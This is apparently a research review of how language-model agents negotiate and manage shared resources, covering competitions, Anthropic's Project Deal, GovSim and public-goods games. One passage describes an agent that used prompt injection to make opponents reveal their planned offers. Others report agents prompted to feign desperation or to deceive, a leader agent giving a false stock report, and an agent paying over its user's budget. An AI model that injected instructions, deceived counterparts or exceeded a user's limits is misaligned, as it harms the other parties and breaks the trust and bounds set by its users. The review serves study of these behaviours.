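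Warmer agents did better on all the main measures, including deals reached, value claimed and value created. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. Expressing gratitude, being positive and asking questions were each associated with more deals, while long conversations were more likely to end without one. Disagreement may have caused the length, though, because two agents that can't agree will keep talking.

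One entry, an agent called "The Art of the Deal", was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It combined warmth with dominance and did well at reaching deals, claiming value and creating it.

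This doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. Participants chose their own styles, and the people who wrote warm prompts may also have been more experienced negotiators or more careful writers. A cleaner test would take one prompt and change only its warmth. Vaccaro and Curhan propose similar experiments, in which researchers set warmth and dominance independently on a numerical scale. They caution that a step from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as a step from 70 to 80, and that the same setting may produce different behaviour in different models.

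Evidence on whether warmth helps human negotiators is mixed. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which warm communication led to worse economic results when people bargained only over price, and another in which displays of positive emotion helped people close deals and win concessions. Power may explain some of the disagreement. In a third study they cite, anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Curhan suggests in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may likewise matter less between agents when one side has little choice but to make a deal.

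### Tactics that suit agents

The overall winner, NegoMate, worked through its role, its priorities and its walk-away point before each negotiation. This is standard advice for people, but an agent can follow it hundreds of times without skipping steps. The agent that earned the most points in multi-issue negotiations also prepared this way and hid its notes from the other side. It ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and left the second-best impression of any agent.

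Another successful agent used prompt injection, which means placing text in a message so that the receiving model treats it as an instruction from its operator. This can work because a model receives both its operator's instructions and its opponent's messages as text, and may confuse the two. The agent got its opponents to reveal the offers they were planning. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the impression it left.

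A person would probably recognise such a request as a trick. In the competition, GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, often failed to do so, but the results don't show how often newer models would fail. Keeping the reservation price out of the agent's prompt would limit the damage.

### Pretending to be desperate

In an early experiment, agents also responded to emotional appeals. For *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built NegotiationArena, a platform with three games. In one, agents traded two kinds of resources. In another, they bargained over an object that cost the seller 40 units of a made-up currency and was worth 60 to the buyer. In the third, one player had $100 to divide, and neither player got anything unless they agreed on a split.

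An ordinary GPT-4 agent played against a second GPT-4 agent that was given no extra instruction, told to fake desperation and beg, or told to be cunning and insult its opponent. Each pairing played each game 80 times. Feigning desperation could raise an agent's payoff by about 20 per cent.

The cunning agent's results show why win rate and average payoff should be considered separately. When dividing the $100, it got the larger share in 82 per cent of the games that had a winner, whereas an ordinary agent in the same position almost never did. But its average payoff was about $49, about the same as the ordinary agent's, because some of its negotiations failed and left both sides with nothing. The win rate excluded these failures because they counted as ties.

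*EmoDistill* (2026) suggests that begging might work because developers train models to be helpful and accommodating, which can be a weakness in bargaining. But an emotional appeal may also carry information. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025), a buyer takes the seller's distress as a sign that the price has reached its floor, though elsewhere a buyer dismisses the other side's appeal as a tactic in its written reasoning.

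*Deal Me Maybe* (Luca, Singh and Lepri, 2026) is the closest test on later models. The researchers assigned emotions to buyers and sellers bargaining over 350 products, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The deal rates in the table are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations, so no valid deal was possible in those cases. The last column is the product of the first two, so it counts a failed negotiation as a discount of zero.

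| Buyer's assigned emotion | Deal rate | Average discount in completed deals | Approximate discount over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 8.6% | 1.3% |
| Sadness | 6.4% | 10.0% | 0.6% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% | 0.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Anger | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sad buyers got slightly better prices than neutral ones when they reached a deal, but they reached fewer than half as many deals. Happy buyers did best overall, which fits the competition's finding about warmth. The prompts also included advice on how to bargain, such as "show moderate flexibility" for sad buyers, but prompts that named only the emotion produced similar deal rates.

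These results don't show whether later models still yield to an opponent that acts desperate. A buyer can be sad without begging, and the same model always played both sides. The buyer also decided whether to accept, so its own persona may have caused many of the failures. The 20 per cent gain was measured on GPT-4 in early 2024, and no comparable test covers the models in use in late 2026.

### A market with real goods

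Most of these experiments used imaginary goods and money, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real ones. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Each person had a $100 budget and did an interview of less than ten minutes, telling Claude what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and what negotiating style to use. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting their users.

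The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought a man the same model of snowboard he already owned, so the number of deals is an imperfect measure of how well an agent serves its user.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time, but only one determined what people actually exchanged. In that version and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know that the models differed. The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

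| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average price was $20.05, so each effect is about an eighth of the price. If the two effects add up, having an Opus buyer and a Haiku seller switch roles would raise the price by $5.13, about a quarter of the average.

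These estimates compare sales of the same item in different versions of the market. Simply comparing average prices gives a larger gap. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents for $24.18 on average, and to other Opus agents for $18.63. But the two groups of sales included different goods, which probably explains much of the $5.55 gap. Anthropic also notes that even the same-item estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

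In a simulated retail market, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they would have if the agents had been equally capable, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*. This result counts against Shah and colleagues' conclusion that better models do not negotiate better.

A stronger model doesn't always gain from facing a weaker one. In NegotiationArena, GPT-4 once offered a fair split of $100, and GPT-3.5 replied with an impossible trade. GPT-4 corrected the mistake twice but then gave away most of its money. The order of play could also matter more than which model was playing. When GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 traded resources, whichever went second won more than 70 per cent of the games that had a winner.

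A weak agent may also break its user's limits. Stanford HAI describes an agent that paid $900 for a phone when its user wanted to spend $500. In Luca and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 agents closed deals in 9.0 per cent of negotiations and exceeded the buyer's budget in 1.8 per cent. The study's formulas indicate that both figures are shares of all negotiations, which would mean that about a fifth of the deals were over budget.

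### Did instructions about style matter?

Some participants in Project Deal asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to negotiate hard. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found an advantage of only about $1, which could be due to chance. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the likelihood of a sale or on the price buyers paid.

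The agents did respond to people's instructions. One man asked his to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout, pretending to wipe away tears as it haggled over a bicycle.

This seems to conflict with the competition, where style mattered. But the competition's participants refined their prompts over several rounds and competed on the results, while Anthropic's employees answered a few interview questions and traded with colleagues. With 69 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic notes some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects how well the agents do.

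### A fair-looking deal can be tilted

Participants hardly noticed when a weaker model put them at a disadvantage. They rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for Opus agents and 4.06 for Haiku agents. But an average near the middle is weak evidence of fairness, because the ratings of deals that were unfair in opposite directions would cancel out.

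Participants also ranked the four sets of goods they would have bought and sold. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. The difference would have been significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if at least 20 had preferred Opus. The survey therefore can't show whether people noticed no difference or a small one. But participants could compare all four outcomes, while a customer of a real service would see only one.

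Customers are likely to be satisfied even with a lopsided deal, because any price within the bargaining range leaves both sides better off than no deal. In Project Deal, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did. Both agents accepted the price each time, so neither deal looks like a mistake by itself, and the $27 difference is apparent only when the two are compared.

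Project Deal was a pilot with volunteers who were coworkers at one company and had little money at stake, since the median price was $12. The company was studying its own models and has since released stronger ones. The experiment shows that a difference between models can change prices without complaints from the people who lose, but its dollar figures are no guide to negotiations over salaries or supply contracts.

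### What changes when the gap is invisible

People also differ in bargaining skill. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research showing that results depend on the individual negotiators as well as on how they interact. A practised car dealer will usually do better than a first-time buyer, and most societies accept this within limits. Agents could narrow such gaps, because someone who bargains badly may do better with a good agent than alone. In Project Deal, Haiku's users did worse than Opus's users, but they may still have done better than they would have without an agent. The experiment can't settle this because it had no group of people who negotiated for themselves.

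A car buyer knows the dealer is practised and can bring a friend, compare prices elsewhere or leave when the conversation becomes uncomfortable. Someone who delegates the purchase to an agent misses these warning signs and sees only a price within the limit they set. The agent's account may not reveal a bad deal, since Takenami and colleagues' GPT-4o buyers reported more satisfaction after paying more.

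When a person bargains poorly, their own deals suffer, but a weak model brings the same weaknesses to the deals of everyone who uses it. If better models cost more, the losses will fall mainly on people who can't afford them. A tactic that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, so an opponent can reuse it with almost no extra effort.

Users can't see what another model would have achieved for them. The company that runs their agent could find out by replaying a sample of negotiations with a stronger model on the user's side, much as Anthropic did with its parallel markets. It could then tell users the average difference in price.

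## Why groups of agents exhaust shared resources

Agents that share a lake or a power reserve can each take what they like, whereas negotiators get nothing until both sides agree. A group sustains cooperation when the resource lasts for the whole simulation and its members keep making good use of it. Survival alone is a weak test because five agents who each took 2 tons a month from GovSim's lake would never exhaust it, but each would catch 24 tons in a year instead of the possible 120.

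A group can exhaust its stock for different reasons. When the lake is full, at 100 tons, the five agents can safely take a total of 50 tons.

An agent may free-ride by deliberately taking more than its share, such as 20 tons when its information shows that 10 tons each would preserve the lake.

An agent may also fail to foresee the combined effect of everyone's harvest. If it considers only its own catch, it can decide to take 50 tons from a stock of 100, expect the remaining 50 to double, and conclude that this does no harm. If five agents reason this way, they ask for 250 tons in total, more than twice the stock.

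Agents may also exhaust a resource because they fail to coordinate on a limit they all accept. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and each wants to preserve it by leaving half. If each expects the other four to take 8 tons apiece, it will calculate that it can take 18 tons itself. When all five do this, they take 90 tons.

Penalties can deter greed, but agents that haven't foreseen the damage need information about it, and agents that all want to preserve the lake need to agree on how much to take.

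### Three scenarios with the same arithmetic

Piatti and colleagues built three versions of GovSim in 2024. The first is the fishery. In the second, five shepherds decide how many flocks to send to a 100-hectare pasture. Each flock eats one hectare of grass, and the remaining grass then doubles. In the third, five factory owners share a river. Each pallet of goods they make pollutes 1 per cent of the water, and the clean share then doubles. In all three versions, the agents hold their first discussion after the first harvest.

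The table shows the share of runs that lasted all twelve months, with five runs per model in each scenario.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Qwen 110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| All other models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

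Eight of the models emptied the lake in the first month of every fishery run, before negotiation had started, so failed negotiation can't have been the cause.

GPT-4 Turbo agents saved the fishery every time but never saved the pasture, although the arithmetic is the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents only have to track fish, whereas the other versions link two quantities, such as sheep and grass. Groups that kept the fishery going also differed in how well they used the lake. GPT-4o agents caught an average of 71 tons each, while GPT-4 Turbo agents caught 109.

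To look for the cause, the researchers gave each model separate sets of 150 problems. In one set, the model had to choose how much to catch without a group to talk to, and no model chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this set accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. Scores on another set, which required the model to form a belief about what the other agents would take, accounted for 82 per cent. These results suggest that groups fail because the agents lack foresight, but more capable models tend to do better at everything, so the correlations can't show which skill made the difference.

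### What discussion contributes

Piatti and colleagues then tested the four models with the highest survival rates without letting the agents discuss. They counted a catch as overuse if it exceeded an equal share of what the group could safely take. Without discussion, overuse rose from about 24 to 45 per cent of all catches. Average survival fell by only one month, a drop that could be due to chance.

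Overuse can rise without causing a collapse, because one agent may exceed its share while others take less. In the fishery, GPT-4o agents exceeded their share in 32 per cent of catches without discussion and in less than 1 per cent with it, but the lake survived every run in both cases. Discussion there mainly made the sharing more equal. It is not a reliable safeguard, because its effect in the pollution version differed between models. GPT-4o groups lasted 9.2 months with discussion and 2.4 without, while Claude 3 Opus groups lasted 1.0 month with discussion and 3.8 without.

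Agents that can't talk may still coordinate if each works out the same division of the work. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reasoning in GovSim without communication. When agents predicted what the others would do and responded to that, the total catch was 207. When each agent derived a division of the work from the situation they all saw and took the part that matched its own label, the total catch was 400.

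Prediction works badly among copies of one model because each copy predicts the others using the reasoning they all share, and then they all respond to that prediction in the same way, as in the example where everyone takes 18 tons. Both kinds of agent received the same information, which suggests that coordination accounts for much of the gap. But an instruction to divide a resource also reminds an agent that others are using it, so the instruction may improve foresight too.

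### A greedy newcomer

In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth arrived. The newcomer's prompt described it as willing to break rules and indifferent to whether any fish remained. Across the three scenarios, 5 of 15 groups survived, compared with 8 of 15 in the ordinary game, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Equality fell more clearly, from 94 to 72 on an index where 100 means identical catches.

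All the fishery groups survived the newcomer, but none of the pasture or pollution groups did. In one fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then cut back after the others talked to it. This suggests that a group can restrain an agent even when its instructions are explicitly greedy. However, the prompt also told the original four agents that they cared about their village, so the newcomer was not the only difference between these groups and the ordinary ones.

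### The sentence that saves the lake

Piatti and colleagues got the largest improvement by adding one sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, the sentence is a warning that the fish population will shrink next month if everyone fishes more than a given number of tons. A program calculates that number from the current stock, and it is 10 when the lake is full.

Agents managed shared resources better when given a sentence based on universalisation, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. Among models that had not already survived every month, it lengthened survival by 4 months on average and raised each agent's total catch by 29 units. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 70B went from failing every fishery run to surviving every one. GPT-4o's groups were already surviving, but their catch rose from 71 to 117 tons per agent, probably because a cautious group can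 also learn from the sentence how much it can safely take.

The sentence doesn't change the agent's goal or payoffs, or forbid anything. A greedy agent could read it and still take 20 tons, more than its share. Since many groups stopped overfishing, greed can't have been the main reason they had failed.

It is harder to tell whether the sentence made up for poor foresight or poor coordination. It contains a reminder of the effect of everyone's harvest, the result of the calculation, and a single figure that all five agents can settle on. Piatti and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to an inability to simulate long-term effects, which fits the first-month collapses. To separate the explanations, researchers could ask agents "What if everyone took as much as you?" without supplying a number. This would help agents that only needed a reminder, but not those that couldn't do the calculation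 or needed a common figure.

*Kant-Q* (2026) helps explain why thinking in terms of everyone's action is so effective. Its agents are programs that learn by trial and error in the GovSim fishery, not language models. When they learned a single action that applied to all of them, each caught the maximum of 120 tons. When they learned to maximise the group's total catch but could act differently from one another, the fish stock also survived, but their catches were unequal and averaged 113 tons. If one choice binds everyone, no agent can free-ride and the group doesn't have to negotiate shares. A language-model agent that reads the universalisation sentence can still act differently from the others, so the sentence works only if the agent acts on it.

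### Repeating the experiment in 2025

In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment with eight of the original models, running each set-up three times. As in the original experiment, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o sustained the fish stock for twelve months, while the smaller models exhausted it within two. Universalisation lengthened survival by 11 months for GPT-3.5 and by 10 months for both sizes of Llama 3, but it did not help the two Llama 2 models. The study did not repeat the pasture or pollution versions, where even the best models had struggled.

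Among the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 caught 119.4 tons per agent without the universalisation sentence. GPT-4o mini emptied the lake in the first month of every run without the sentence, but reached the maximum of 120 tons every time when it was included.

Curvo and colleagues also translated the instructions into Japanese to test whether a language associated with a more collectivist culture would make agents more cooperative. Survival hardly changed. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months, GPT-4o lasted 11 and GPT-4o mini lasted 1. But DeepSeek-V3's catch fell to 85.8 tons, so the language may affect how efficiently a group uses the lake even when it survives.

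Changing the story had a much larger effect. In a new version, agents had to remove rubbish from a shared house before it became unliveable. Curvo and colleagues describe this version as mathematically equivalent to the fishery, yet most of the models that had emptied the lake kept the house liveable for all twelve months. GPT-4o mini did so in every run without the universalisation sentence. Some groups discussed a rota, which never happened in the fishery.

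The researchers compare this to loss aversion, the tendency to take greater risks to avoid a loss than to achieve a gain. Another explanation may be that the models' training text contains many more household rotas than fishing quotas. Either way, a model that fails in the fishery can still cooperate in other settings.

The last new experiment mixed models in one fishery.

| Group | Runs that survived | Average months survived |
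|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o mini | all | 12.0 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o mini | a third | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o mini | none | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o mini | none | 1.3 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o mini | none | 3.7 |

GPT-4o mini overfished in the first month and then cut back when stronger agents asked it to. Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can improve weak ones, but the last row shows that persuasion may come too late. In one discussion, a DeepSeek-V3 agent responded to a 20-ton catch by proposing a limit of 10 tons each, which is safe only when the lake is full. If the other four agents had taken 10 tons each that month, a group that then kept to this limit would run out of fish in the fourth month, about when the GPT-4 Turbo groups did. The DeepSeek-V3 groups survived because their agents took less than usual while the stock was low.

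### Groups of up to 256 agents

GovSim's groups are small enough for everyone to talk, but many assistants using the same online service would be strangers, affecting one another only through the service. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

Each model was told to be either collective or selfish, wrote a strategy in words, and then turned the strategy into code. The code played 20 rounds in groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 agents, with no further calls to the model. Agents couldn't talk and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

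The strategies played three games. In the public-goods game, each agent keeps one unit or contributes it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of 4 but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the group contributes. In the common-pool game, agents choose between restrained extraction and intensive extraction, which takes twice as much. The stock refills completely if everyone is restrained and is gone in one round if everyone extracts intensively. The growth formula implies that the stock will eventually run out if fewer than two-thirds of the agents are consistently restrained.

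None of the three models was the most cooperative in every game. Gemini did best in the public-goods game, where its groups achieved good results even when every strategy was selfish, while GPT groups with a selfish majority came close to the worst possible result. In the collective-risk game, Claude needed the fewest collective strategies for a good outcome, about 40 per cent of the group. In the common-pool game, Gemini's groups of 4 did well whatever their mix of strategies, but its group of 64 achieved only half of the possible welfare even when every strategy was collective. All-collective groups of Claude or GPT did well at any size. A developer who tested only groups of 4 could therefore have chosen the wrong model for a large deployment.

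Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. The table shows their final welfare, where 0 per cent is the worst total the game allows and 100 per cent is the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, at least four in five users ended up with selfish agents. Small groups help sustain cooperation because some consist entirely of collective agents, whose high earnings attract imitators. If half of all users have collective agents, one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of them, but almost no group of 64 will.

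Greed clearly matters, since half of the strategies come from a request to be selfish, and these spread when agents copy the highest earners. But Gemini's all-collective groups show that good intentions are not enough to protect a shared resource. The results describe where such copying leads if nothing interferes, and Willis and colleagues present them as indications of risk, not forecasts. The outcome might differ if users stayed loyal to a product or agents could negotiate.

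### A power reserve drained by its own users

In GovSim, an agent that overfishes can get a larger catch for a while. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, July 2026), by contrast, describes groups of agents that failed to keep their own electricity supply going, even though that was their goal.

In one simulation, four copies of one model each manage a small electricity user. Each user has a solar-type surplus by day and needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at night. After using its surplus, each is still 2.75 kWh short, so the group is short 11 kWh. The agents can draw this from a shared reserve, switch off some of their demand, or contribute part of their surplus to the reserve. They can't talk to one another or see each other's past withdrawals, and they don't know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

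The reserve regrows by

r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the stock, K the capacity and r the growth rate. Regrowth is highest when the reserve is half full. The researchers changed only r, so that the group's shortfall ranged from 80 to 120 per cent of the highest possible regrowth. At 120 per cent, the most the reserve can regrow in a round is 9.17 kWh. To stay within that, each agent would have to save a little under half a kilowatt-hour, about 5 per cent of its night-time demand.

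They compared the agents with two computed benchmarks. In the planner benchmark, a planner chooses one policy for all four users to give the group the best service over time. In the open-access benchmark, each user chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both depend on γ, the weight of the next round relative to the present one. At γ = 0.95, a shortage twelve rounds away counts 54 per cent as much as one now, and at γ = 0.90 it counts 28 per cent as much.

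The table shows the reserve gap, which is how far the stock fell below the half-full level on average, as a fraction of that level. At γ = 0.95, the gap was zero in every condition under both benchmarks.

| Shortfall relative to highest regrowth | GPT-5.4 mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 | Open access, γ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 110% | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
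| 120% | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 |

The planner's result shows that the group could have avoided depleting the reserve. The open-access result shows that even purely selfish users could have preserved it if they had given the future enough weight. The agents behaved more like selfish users who give the future little weight.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call the overuse self-defeating because the agents that drained the reserve later needed it themselves. In the scarcest condition, 29 of the 30 groups effectively emptied it. They then had to buy energy from the public grid, more than 93 per cent of it in the second half of the run.

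The comparison doesn't prove that the models are impatient because, as the researchers acknowledge, poor planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern. The open-access calculation also finds one stable outcome without ruling out others. An agent that expects the others to drain the reserve may achieve little by holding back, so four agents that can't reassure one another could all overuse it even if they cared about the future.

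### Is it only bad arithmetic?

Weak models' poor arithmetic and odd prompts explain much of the collapse in the 2024 results. GPT-4o mini went from the worst possible catch to the best when a program did the calculation for it, and models that failed in a fishing scenario succeeded in one about household rubbish. These failures still matter to anyone who deploys an agent, because the agent will have to do its own calculations from whatever description it receives.

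The objection applies less well to the energy study. The prompt warned the agents that heavy use could reduce future capacity, and they saw the expected regrowth every round. Under the same prompt, they preserved the reserve when regrowth was sufficient, so the wording alone didn't cause the depletion. If arithmetic were the problem, more time to reason should also have helped. In the scarcest condition, it cut Gemini's reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102 but didn't help GPT or Grok.

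Groups in the simulations by Willis and colleagues collapsed even though the models wrote their strategies as code, which meant the agents' choices didn't depend on how well a model read the game's history each round. Agents in Rehm's fishery wrote laws that would have saved their group and then rejected those laws in a vote, so they hadn't simply failed to find a remedy.

Different generations of models therefore seem to exhaust shared resources for different reasons. The small models of 2024 mostly failed to foresee the combined effect of five catches on the lake. Later models can probably predict this in a simple fishery, but they still overuse a resource when they have to make sacrifices without knowing whether the others will.

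This conclusion is based largely on tests with cheaper models and low reasoning effort. A search of research papers in October 2026 found no GovSim-type results for models released since July. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published in August, still ran GovSim on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The strongest current models would probably pass the original fishery test, as DeepSeek-V3 had by 2025. A scarce resource that regrows more slowly would be a better test, especially if the agents could talk in only some runs.

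## Leaders, sanctions and norms in shared-resource games

Human communities often manage a shared fishery or pasture by making their own rules and watching one another, as the political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Several research groups have given language-model agents similar institutions. An institution can change what agents know (a monthly report of every catch), what they gain or lose (a fine), or who decides (an election). Most institutions do more than one of these, so it can be hard to tell which change helped.

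### Electing a leader for the fishery

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) added elections to GovSim's fishery. In their version, AgentElect, four of the eight agents stand for leader and the other four vote. Each candidate has a persona based on how much it values others' outcomes relative to its own. An altruistic candidate gives up income to help others, and a prosocial one tries to make everyone do well, itself included. An individualistic candidate pursues only its own income, and a competitive one tries to beat the others.

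Each month, the candidates write agendas that set out their principles, quotas and plans for enforcement. The voters read the agendas in random order, and the candidate with the most votes wins. All eight agents then choose their catches in private. Only the leader sees the true figures, which it reports to the group before opening the discussion.

The leader therefore controls information, but nothing enforces its quota. In one discussion, an altruistic leader proposed 4.1 tons each. An individualist agent that had caught 20 tons the month before asked for 6. Four other agents agreed, and the leader settled on 5.5.

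The fish multiply each month by a random factor between 1 and 3, and a run lasts up to six months. Faulkner and colleagues ran each set-up ten times. The table shows averages for agents prompted to be honest.

| Model and group size | Months: no leader | Months: elected leader | Months: permanent prosocial leader | Total tons: no leader | Total tons: elected leader | Total tons: permanent prosocial leader |
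|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 118 | 179 | 221 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 153 | 178 | 173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 114 | 213 | 224 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 161 | 173 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised welfare, measured as the group's total catch, by 55.4 per cent and survival time by 128.6 per cent. An equally weighted average of their separate results for each model, group size and honesty setting gives smaller gains of about 43 per cent for welfare and 58 per cent for survival time.

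Leaders also helped Gemini and GPT-4o groups in different ways. Leaderless Gemini groups survived almost every run, but their eight agents together caught only about 19 tons a month. With an elected leader they caught about 37, so the leader mainly helped a cautious group fish more. In GPT-4o groups, the leader mainly prevented an early collapse.

In other runs where the prompt allowed agents to conceal their reasoning and manipulate information, groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents lasted 3.3 months with an elected leader and 3.4 without one. Gemini groups with elected leaders did about as well as before. One competitive leader listed catches totaling 144 tons from a lake that held 100, then claimed that 56 tons remained. Faulkner and colleagues interpret this as false reassurance. It could also be a mistake, because 56 tons would remain if the fish doubled before the harvest instead of after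 it.

### Who won, and whether the election mattered

Altruistic and prosocial candidates won most elections, while competitive candidates often got no votes. GPT-4o voters often favoured the altruist, and GPT-4.1 voters more consistently chose a prosocial candidate. Individualists were competitive only among Gemini agents, especially when the prompt allowed deception. (Candidates couldn't vote, so none of them could win by voting for itself.)

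The voters' choice was fairly easy. The prompt told candidates to keep their orientation secret, but one individualist stated in its agenda that its primary goal was to catch as much as possible, and it listed manipulation among its methods. The elections show that voters reject openly selfish candidates, but they don't show whether voters can detect a candidate that hides its aims.

A larger problem with the comparison to leaderless groups is that those groups contain only neutral agents, whereas half the agents in each group that elects a leader have personas. An altruist that catches very little leaves more fish in the lake even if it never wins an election. A fairer test would keep the same eight agents and remove the vote.

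Groups with a permanent leader give better evidence about leadership, because only one agent has a persona. With a permanent prosocial leader, GPT-4o groups caught roughly 38 tons a month, compared with 62 in leaderless groups. The leader's own restraint can explain only a few tons of that difference, so the other seven agents must also have caught less.

In Faulkner and colleagues' simulations, groups with a permanent prosocial leader outlasted elected groups in all eight combinations of model, group size and honesty setting, and caught more in seven. Elected groups caught 16.7 per cent more and lasted 35.5 per cent longer than groups with permanent leaders overall, but that comparison includes permanent competitive leaders, whose groups nearly always collapsed in the first month. An election is useful protection against a bad leader when nobody knows which candidate would lead well, but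 a designer who can write the leader's prompt may not need one.

Elected groups also shared the catch less equally. On an index where 1 means identical catches, GPT-4o's elected groups scored 0.79 and those with a permanent prosocial leader scored 0.97. When there was one candidate of each type, the competitive candidate caught about 11 tons a month and the altruist less than 5.

### Paying into a common pot

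In a fishery, agents cooperate by holding back. In a public-goods game, such as the one in Willis and colleagues' simulations, they cooperate by paying into a common pot, which the game multiplies and divides equally among all players. With four players, 10 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6,

payoff = 10 − own contribution + (1.6 × total contributions) / 4.

Each token given returns 0.4 to each of the four players, including the giver. The giver loses 0.6 per token, but the group as a whole gains 0.6. The table shows what happens when each player gives all 10 tokens or none.

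| Players who give | Payoff to each giver | Payoff to each non-giver |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | – |
| 3 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 8 | 18 |
| 1 | 4 | 14 |
| 0 | – | 10 |

A player earns 6 more by keeping its tokens, whatever the others do. If all four keep their tokens, each gets 10 instead of the 16 they would get if all contributed.

Suppose players can now pay 1 token to take 3 from someone else. If three givers each punish the free-rider once, its payoff falls from 22 to 13, less than the 16 it would have earned by giving. If only two punish, it gets 16 and loses nothing by free-riding. But each punisher also pays 1 token, so each giver would prefer the others to do the punishing. Punishment is therefore a second public good that agents can leave others to provide.

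### Choosing a group with sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would spend tokens to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with 20 tokens each. In every round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each group had its own pot, and contributions to it were multiplied by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, an agent could spend one token to either give another member 1 token or take away 3. Agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so they couldn't build reputations.

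With no punishment, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that gave 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose group with sanctions | Free-riding | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
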